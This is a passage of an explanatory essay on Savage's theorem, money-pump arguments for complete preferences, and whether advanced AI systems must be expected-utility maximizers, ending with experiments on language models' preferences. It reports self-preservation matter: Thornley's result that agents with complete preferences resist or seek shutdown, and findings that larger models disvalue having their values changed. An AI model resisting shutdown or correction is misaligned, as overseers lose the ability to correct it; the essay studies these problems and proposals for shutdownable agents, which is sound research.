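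Unlike Savage's theorem, this theorem connects dominance with expected utility. But it supplies only the probabilities. The example began with a utility for each result in each state, and the theorem applies only to agents that already have complete and transitive preferences. Thornley explains that the proof finds the probabilities by comparing policies, each represented as a list of numbers, one for each set of circumstances. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function, so its policies can't be represented this way and the proof fails. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

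### A money pump for the Allais pattern

Other arguments concern one postulate at a time. An agent with the common preferences in Allais's problem prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. In Savage's lottery, gamble 3 pays $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, and gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11.

The agent holds gamble 3 and pays a penny to swap it for gamble 4. It then learns whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, gamble 4 now gives a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, while gamble 3 would give $500,000 for certain. Suppose the agent prefers the certain sum and pays another penny to swap back. It has then spent two pennies to hold the gamble it started with. If the winning ticket is one of the other 89, the agent wins nothing, as it would have with gamble 3, but has spent a penny. Whichever ticket wins, it would have done better to keep gamble 3.

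An agent may instead prefer the 10-in-11 chance at that point, as the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² does. If this agent starts with gamble 2, a similar pump works against it. The agent pays to swap gamble 2 for gamble 1, then pays to swap back on learning that one of the first eleven tickets won. So one of the two pumps works whichever option the agent prefers at that stage.

Both pumps work only if the agent ignores its earlier plan when it decides whether to swap back. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this objection to such arguments in general. An agent that starts with gamble 3 can keep it, swap once and stay with gamble 4, or swap and swap back. If it compares these plans in advance, it will see that the third is worse than the first, and it will choose the second. If it then keeps to that plan, it pays one penny for a gamble it prefers and loses nothing by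 its own standards.

Savage called comparing whole plans in advance the "Look before you leap" principle. He treated a choice between f and g made after learning whether an event obtains as an advance choice among four plans: f in either case, g in either case, f if the event obtains and g if it doesn't, or the reverse. P2 ensures that the best choice for one case does not depend on what happens in the other. If an agent violates P2, the best choice for one case may depend on the other, but the agent can still pick the plan it likes best. Savage's framework therefore gives no reason to expect the second swap, and the money pump supports P2 only with a further premise about how agents choose over time.

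Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends such a premise in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up. On this view, an agent that has just learned that one of the first eleven tickets won should choose as if it had faced that choice from the start. An agent that keeps to its plan takes an option it would otherwise reject, only because it had planned to. The main dispute is over whether that is irrational.

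Agents who plan ahead but cannot commit to a plan can still be led into a sure loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on agents with cyclic preferences even if they reason backward from the last choice. Suppose you have the pizza preferences and can either buy onion now for a penny or wait. If you wait, you can have pineapple free, or wait again and choose between mushroom and onion, both free. At the last stage you would choose mushroom. You prefer pineapple to mushroom, so you would take pineapple at the second stage. Foreseeing this, you pay the penny for onion now, although you could have had onion free by waiting twice.

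### A money pump for completeness

Completeness can seem to hold by definition, because an agent that must choose between two options and prefers neither can seem to be indifferent by default. Savage proposed testing for indifference by adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the options, since a person who was indifferent will then choose that one. He thought the test imperfect, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus, but he preferred it to asking people to introspect.

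The test can also show that a person is not indifferent. In an example adapted from Thornley, A is a Fabergé egg and a dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is your long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference between A-minus and B, and still have none between A and B. In that case you have a preferential gap between A-minus and B, because if you were indifferent between them, the extra dollar would make you prefer A to B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) derives the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness, and concludes that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

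P1 rules out preferential gaps. In it, Savage required that of any two acts, at least one is not preferred to the other, which is hard to deny, and that the relation "is not preferred to" is transitive. In the example, A is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A-minus, so by transitivity A must not be preferred to A-minus. Yet you do prefer A, because it gives you an extra dollar. Savage knew that people feel a kind of indecision that differs from indifference. He still expected that allowing for it would prove "a blind alley", because the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism, though he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

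The money pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson discusses, uses the same three options. You start with A, and someone offers you B in exchange. You have no preference between them, so you might accept. They then offer you A-minus for B, and again you might accept. If you accept both trades, you have given up a dollar for nothing, and this can happen even if you knew about both offers in advance.

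But you only *might* accept, because your preferences don't require you to make either trade. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have traded A for B, you refuse to trade B for A-minus.

He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between C and D, and the policy now rules out C because the agent likes it less than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it liked D even less than C. By transitivity, it would then like D less than A as well. But the agent would not have turned down A if it liked both C and D less.

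A commenter pointed out, and Thornley accepted, that the policy should apply only until the agent learns something new about how its gambles turned out. Suppose the agent turns down a safe prize for a better lottery and the lottery goes badly. It should then be free to trade its poor result for something slightly worse than the safe prize.

Thornley also considers a simpler rule from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, that you trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. This blocks the pump above but can make you miss an improvement. If you could trade A for B and then B for something better than A, you would refuse the first trade unless you strictly preferred B to A.

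Gustafsson has a second pump that does not rely on "might". He argues that ending up with A-minus when you could have had A is irrational, and that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Taking A-minus over B cannot be that choice, because you have no preference between them and, on his view, the past is irrelevant. The mistake must therefore be giving up A. He concludes that you must take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B, and he builds a pump that forces an agent who obeys this rule to lose.

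One commenter on Thornley's post finds the rule implausible. If you cannot rank apples and bananas, the rule requires you to take a banana now instead of waiting for a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though you could wait and choose the apple. Thornley's own reply is that Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is a prediction about AI. To make that prediction, one would have to assume that an advanced agent's choices will in fact be unaffected by its past, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample.

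Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence (the counterpart of P2 for gambles with known probabilities). For continuity, he finds only "almost" a money-pump argument. Thornley notes that the arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the rest do not apply to agents with preferential gaps.

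### The replies to Thornley

Some critics object to the title of Thornley's post because they define a coherence theorem more broadly, as any result showing that an agent that satisfies certain principles has a certain property. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes two classes of result, one about dominated strategies and another that links features of an agent's decisions or beliefs to a mathematical structure. Savage's theorem fits the second description. One critic compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. Thornley answers that people may use the term as they like. The critics are right that there are coherence theorems in the broad sense, but, as Thornley argues, these do not establish the first premise of the argument, which is specifically about dominated strategies.

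Yudkowsky replied that completeness is easy to add. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he expected the agent not to object. Once money pumps had established completeness and transitivity, he argued, the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the case for expected-utility maximization. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy would refuse some of these swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies but can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. He compared Thornley's case to a rock, which can't be exploited because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent among all options, so its preferences are complete. His example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap between A and B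 and between A-minus and B. He did not describe what such an agent would do in a realistic setting.

A related exchange shows that avoiding dominated strategies is a weak standard. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it chose C, it would later pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. Foreseeing this, it takes A at once, and would even pay a penny to do so. Without the later offers, though, it would sometimes choose C, so it is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He also said he had become less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems know in advance which trades they will be offered. Without that knowledge, this agent can lose money.

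A more serious reply is that an agent following Thornley's policy may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has turned down B for A, it must act as if it prefers A to anything worse than B. Thornley accepts that no gaps would remain in its behavior after a wide enough variety of choices, but says that this might take a very long time or never happen.

Chance can create the problem even without an earlier choice. Suppose a coin is tossed. On heads you can have the egg, or the album and $100, and on tails you can have the album, or the egg and $100. If the $100 isn't enough to give you a preference in either case, you could take the egg on heads and the album on tails without acting against any preference. But this plan gives you even chances of the egg and the album, and the opposite plan gives you the same chances plus $100. Thornley's policy doesn't rule out the worse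 plan, since you have turned nothing down before the toss, so you would have to compare whole plans to avoid it.

An agent that does so will look more like an expected-utility maximizer. We can often describe incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If the set is finite and the agent may randomize, the reasoning behind the complete class theorem shows that any undominated plan maximizes the expected value of some weighted average of these functions. In a similar example from Yudkowsky's essay, a hospital administrator must choose between saving children and saving old people. Unless he trades one against the other at a consistent rate across all his decisions, he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

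The agent's preferences do not fix the weights in such an average, and the agent can use different weights in separate problems. But if it planned its whole life as one act, it would face only one problem and could not vary the weights. The "Look before you leap" principle protects an agent that violates P2 from the first money pump, and it pushes an agent with preferential gaps toward behaving as if it had none.

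### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

The dispute matters in practice because some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can turn off. Thornley has proved that an agent with complete preferences will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. He also proved that an agent with complete preferences will often have one of these two preferences if it is discriminating enough to be useful.

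*The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) proposes training agents to have preferential gaps between being shut down at different times. If an agent were merely indifferent, any small advantage to staying on would give it a reason to resist shutdown, but with a preferential gap, a small advantage need not matter. If the coherence argument were sound, an agent with such gaps would be vulnerable to exploitation, and a capable one might be expected to lose them.

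Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also drop completeness, but for a human's preferences. In their model, a robot learns what the human wants from the human's choices and then decides whether to act or defer. They prove that the robot always remains under supervision if the human is rational. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utilities. A human forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, and so look less than rational to the robot. They drop completeness to extend their results to this case.

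Their solution to the shutdown problem drops continuity instead. They give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task, so no gain on the task can make up for evading shutdown. This requires lexicographic utilities, which rank options first by whether they respect the instruction and then by the task only to break ties. Savage's continuity condition, P6, excludes such preferences. Gustafsson could find no full money-pump argument for continuity.

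## What would coherence tell us about an AI system?

If the coherence argument succeeds, we can represent every sufficiently advanced AI system as maximizing expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that this doesn't imply the behavior that people who worry about such systems usually imagine, in which a system pursues some goal across many situations and gathers money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. His reason is that we can represent any system this way.

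### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah's construction starts from a list of what an agent would do after each possible history. A history is everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. The construction assigns utility 1 to every history that the agent's behavior produces and 0 to all others. The agent is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximizes expected utility.

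One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose a list of random digits makes it twitch left, then right, then right again. Three twitches, each left or right, allow eight histories. The construction gives left-right-right a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, so each of the robot's twitches is optimal.

A robot that aimed to twitch as often as possible might be dangerous, since it would have a reason to guard its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. The robot in the example has no such reason. If its battery dies after the second twitch, its history is left-right-stop, and the construction assigns a utility of 1 to that history instead. You have to know what the robot does before you can write down its utility function, so you can't use the function to predict what the robot will do.

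Shah also imagines an AI that can foresee the exact result of every action. It doesn't need probabilities, so most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't constrain it, except that its preferences must be transitive. The usual fears about AI apply to this system as much as to any other, but it would be very odd if they followed from transitivity alone.

Ronny Fernandez accepts the construction but thinks it misses an important connection between utility and goals. He asks whether expected utility is the *best* way to predict a system. To predict the twitching robot, a program could just print its list of twitches. A program that modeled the whole world and picked whatever scores highest on Shah's utility function would be longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, even someone who could work through the code by hand would usually predict its move better by asking which move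 would win. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the best model of it is an expected-utility maximizer, and he expects this to be true of most systems more intelligent than we are.

Shah replied that this definition depends partly on who is doing the predicting. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, but they have no reason to fear their laptops. A defender of the definition answered that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it contains a more powerful optimizer, so a mouse can have goals and still be harmless. Fernandez and Shah agree on the main point, that having some utility function is not evidence of having a goal.

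### What may count as a consequence

Other critics object that the construction assigns utilities to whole histories, including the agent's own moves. The construction generally fails if utility can depend only on outcomes, such as what the agent ends up with. If more money is better, a utility function for slices and pennies cannot favor the series of trades that cost the person with cyclic pizza preferences a penny, but a utility function for histories can. One critic adds that training would remove such exotic preferences anyway. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, penalizes going around in circles in almost any environment that scores later outcomes.

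Besides assuming that the agent's preferences are over outcomes, we must assume that it prefers some outcomes to others. An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes maximizes expected utility whatever it does. Shah considers both to be extra assumptions. He thinks there may be good reasons to make them, for example that people want systems that get results and train them accordingly. But no coherence theorem includes such facts about people and training.

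Another reply appeals to what an agent would choose in situations that never arise. One run of the robot fits countless utility functions, but a full account of what an agent would choose from other sets of options can rule out all of them. The two common choices in Allais's problem do this when the consequences are sums of money. Shah agreed that expected utility has content when we know this much, but he asked where the knowledge would come from in an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent. He also agreed that the theorems constrain behavior when it is obvious what counts as a resource, as it often is in a particular case, such as a bacterium swimming in search of food.

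Savage faced the same question about consequences. He defended P3 against the example of the bathing suit and the tennis racket by describing the consequences more finely. Taken to its limit, this method makes each consequence a whole history. But a history that includes rain cannot occur if it stays dry, so nobody can choose between the same two histories in both kinds of weather, which is the comparison P3 is about. Savage's theorem also requires preferences among acts that attach any consequence to any state. If the consequences are histories, most of these acts are impossible, such as twitching left and getting a history in which you twitched right.

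So P3 can fail if the consequences are described too coarsely, and no real choice can contradict it if each consequence is a whole history. Expected utility yields predictions only with a level of detail between these two, and the person applying the theorem has to supply that description.

### Would advanced agents avoid dominated strategies?

The coherence argument also needs the premise that advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a version of this premise against Shah. She describes three sources of pressure toward coherence: an agent that notices its own incoherence has a reason to correct it, the people or selection processes that produce agents may favor coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

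Grace thinks this pressure depends on the agent's internal workings, not on how its behavior looks. She imagines an assistant that offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by switching to an evenings-only deal. You now pay $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted this series of purchases. But if the assistant internally favors gym access and saving money, and weighs them inconsistently from one purchase to the next, then it or whoever built it has a reason to change its internal workings.

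Grace also expects such changes to go in a predictable direction. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start preferring some exact sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and more forcefully pursue what it already cared about. Coherence therefore makes goal-directed behavior more likely, though it rules out no behavior.

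The ball example also shows where pressure toward coherence may be absent. An agent that prefers fifteen blue balls to ten, but has no preference between either amount and a red ball, has a preferential gap. Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down would protect it from loss without setting an exchange rate between red and blue balls. A commenter on Grace's essay similarly suggested that an agent might adopt a low-effort fix for whatever money pump it meets, because full coherence sounds demanding. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the pressure does not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

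Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have such preferences inside it. Grace tentatively identifies them by the behavior they tend to produce, which again makes her account vulnerable to Shah's construction. Ngo compares expected utility to health points in video games. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but they would be a poor guide for someone designing an artificial liver. A commenter replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that rational doctors must use something like health points to decide whom to treat first.

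Shah's own objection to Grace is narrower. He accepts that an agent with weak goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, but he doubts that being intelligent leads to having goals in the first place. He questions, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cares about anything. Grace agreed that the pressure probably does not exist for systems with no goals, so they differ little on what coherence proves.

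Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to treat agents as utility maximizers. Competition may select against agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning gives a system an explicit numerical objective. His example of exploitation is an agent with cyclic preferences, the case where money-pump arguments are most convincing. The example doesn't show that competition would also remove preferential gaps.

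Levine also gives reasons for doubt. A perfect maximizer needs unlimited computing power. With ten options at each of twenty steps, it would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences of actions. And a system trained to earn reward often does not adopt reward as its goal, especially when used in conditions unlike its training.

He describes an alternative from neuroscience, in which an agent is an "active predictor". Its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to bring them about. For example, someone whose goal is a normal body temperature would treat a chill as a surprise and dress more warmly. The logarithm of each probability works as a utility, so this part of the theory is expected utility in a different notation. But the agent also values information directly, as an easier substitute for long-range planning. It may therefore spend effort on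 learning things it never uses, which an expected-utility maximizer with the same goal would not do.

Even if a system maximizes expected utility, its behavior may not reveal its goals. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt for agents whose utility function is already known. If such an agent chooses well under enough different changes to its environment, an observer can work out its model of cause and effect from its choices. If the utility function is unknown, the same behavior can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, as Jones's choices among car tickets did.

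### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits the choices of existing language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and required it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per prompt. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

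Because models do not always give the same answer, the researchers fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome. The probability of choosing x over y is then

> P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Shah's construction cannot guarantee a good fit here, because the experimenters fixed the outcomes in advance. There are 124,750 possible pairs and only 1,000 fitted numbers, so a model could easily answer in ways that no such function fits.

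The fitted utilities matched choices held back for testing more closely in larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

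Two of the experiments bear on the dispute between Shah, Grace and Ngo. In 20 simple scenarios, the larger the model, the more its valuation of a situation depended on where the situation was likely to lead, as it would for an agent that cares about outcomes. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. The researchers could also predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activations, more accurately for larger models. This is some evidence that the utilities correspond to something inside the model, though a pattern that predicts choices need not cause them.

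The study's most worrying results concern what the models preferred. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower utility to having their values changed, but also to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power. A utility function could fit the opposite preferences just as well, so we cannot tell from a model's coherence whether it is safe.

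### Can a forced choice reveal a preferential gap?

The claim that larger models have more complete preferences is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently a model chose between two options, averaged over many pairs. But a model could choose without confidence because it is indifferent, which is consistent with complete preferences, or because it has a preferential gap, which is not. It must answer "A" or "B" in either case.

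The researchers noticed that some models choose "A" for certain pairs whichever option comes first, and they interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Indifference would explain these choices, but so would a preferential gap, because both changes were large. Savage's test uses a small bonus. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it could not be indifferent at both amounts unless the extra $100 was worth nothing to it. One would still have to rule out noise, and the fitted model makes this harder because it can represent a preferential gap as larger variance.

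*Incoherent Values?* (2026) has material that could help with such a test. Its researchers made seven versions of each of 146 outcomes, graded from least to most worth choosing, and asked GPT-5.5 to choose between versions of the same outcome. A test for gaps would instead compare each of two neighboring versions with an unrelated outcome.

One could also let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers them "Equal" and "Depends" as separate answers to moral dilemmas, and excludes both when it constructs rankings. But models may not use such answers when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a description of someone's preferences that left some bundles of goods incomparable. When asked about those bundles, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched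 question that had a definite answer. The experiment concerned another person's preferences, but it suggests that a model's failure to give such answers is poor evidence that its own preferences have no such gaps.

### Tests of the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They used small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen3, Olmo3 and Llama 3.1 families. Models that reason in text before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than models that do not.

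In these tests, models could answer "Indifferent", but "incomparable" counted as a violation of completeness. A choice that changed with the order of the options also counted as a violation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues interpret that behavior as indifference, which is compatible with completeness.

To test continuity, Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and a model passed if it switched between the options only once. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so these tests partly measured whether it could follow that instruction.

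The published example for independence is also too easy. It offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the $30 gamble, including someone with the common preferences in Allais's problem. A harder test would use Allais's gambles and not tell the model what to maximize. In a separate experiment that didn't tell models what to maximize, reasoning models tended to choose the option with the higher expected payoff.

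Two studies of newer models suggest that consistent answers may not carry over to other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the preferences passed the transitivity checks. But the study reports that these preferences failed to work as incentives, leaving a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior.

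In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical judgments about what a person wants. If a model says the person would pay $10 for one item and $7 for another, it should also say they would pay $3 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. These judgments concerned people's preferences rather than the models' own.

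### Which results bear on Savage?

Most of these experiments do not test the distinctive feature of Savage's theorem, the derivation of probabilities from preferences. The studies of fixed outcomes test only whether a model ranks those outcomes consistently. The tests of continuity and independence use gambles with stated probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. Both theorems assume transitivity and completeness, but Savage's P1 requires them for all acts, including those whose results depend on events of unknown probability.

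Mazeika and colleagues included some uncertain events without stated probabilities. They compared a model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average of its utilities for wins by individual candidates, and found that the two grew closer as models improved. This test is nearer to Richard Jeffrey's theory than to Savage's, because it averages over the ways an event could happen and involves no choice between acts.

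The experiment closest to Savage's concerns is a version of Ellsberg's problem by Tak and colleagues. A model could bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from one with 50 balls in unknown proportion. Most models almost always chose the known urn. A model could make this choice without violating P2 if it assigned red a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. To show a violation, the experimenters would also have to offer the bet on black. A model that preferred the known urn for both colors would have to give red and black each a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

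*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test that examines beliefs and preferences together. In such experiments, a subject typically divides a budget among assets that each pay out in a different state, at prices that vary from round to round. The test determines whether any single combination of probabilities and utilities could explain all the purchases. According to *Revealed Rationality*, an earlier study found large models broadly consistent with expected utility but did not test beliefs and preferences together. Another found that the probabilities models report do not fully match their decisions. That mismatch alone would not violate Savage's postulates, because he derives probabilities from a person's choices, not from what the person reports.
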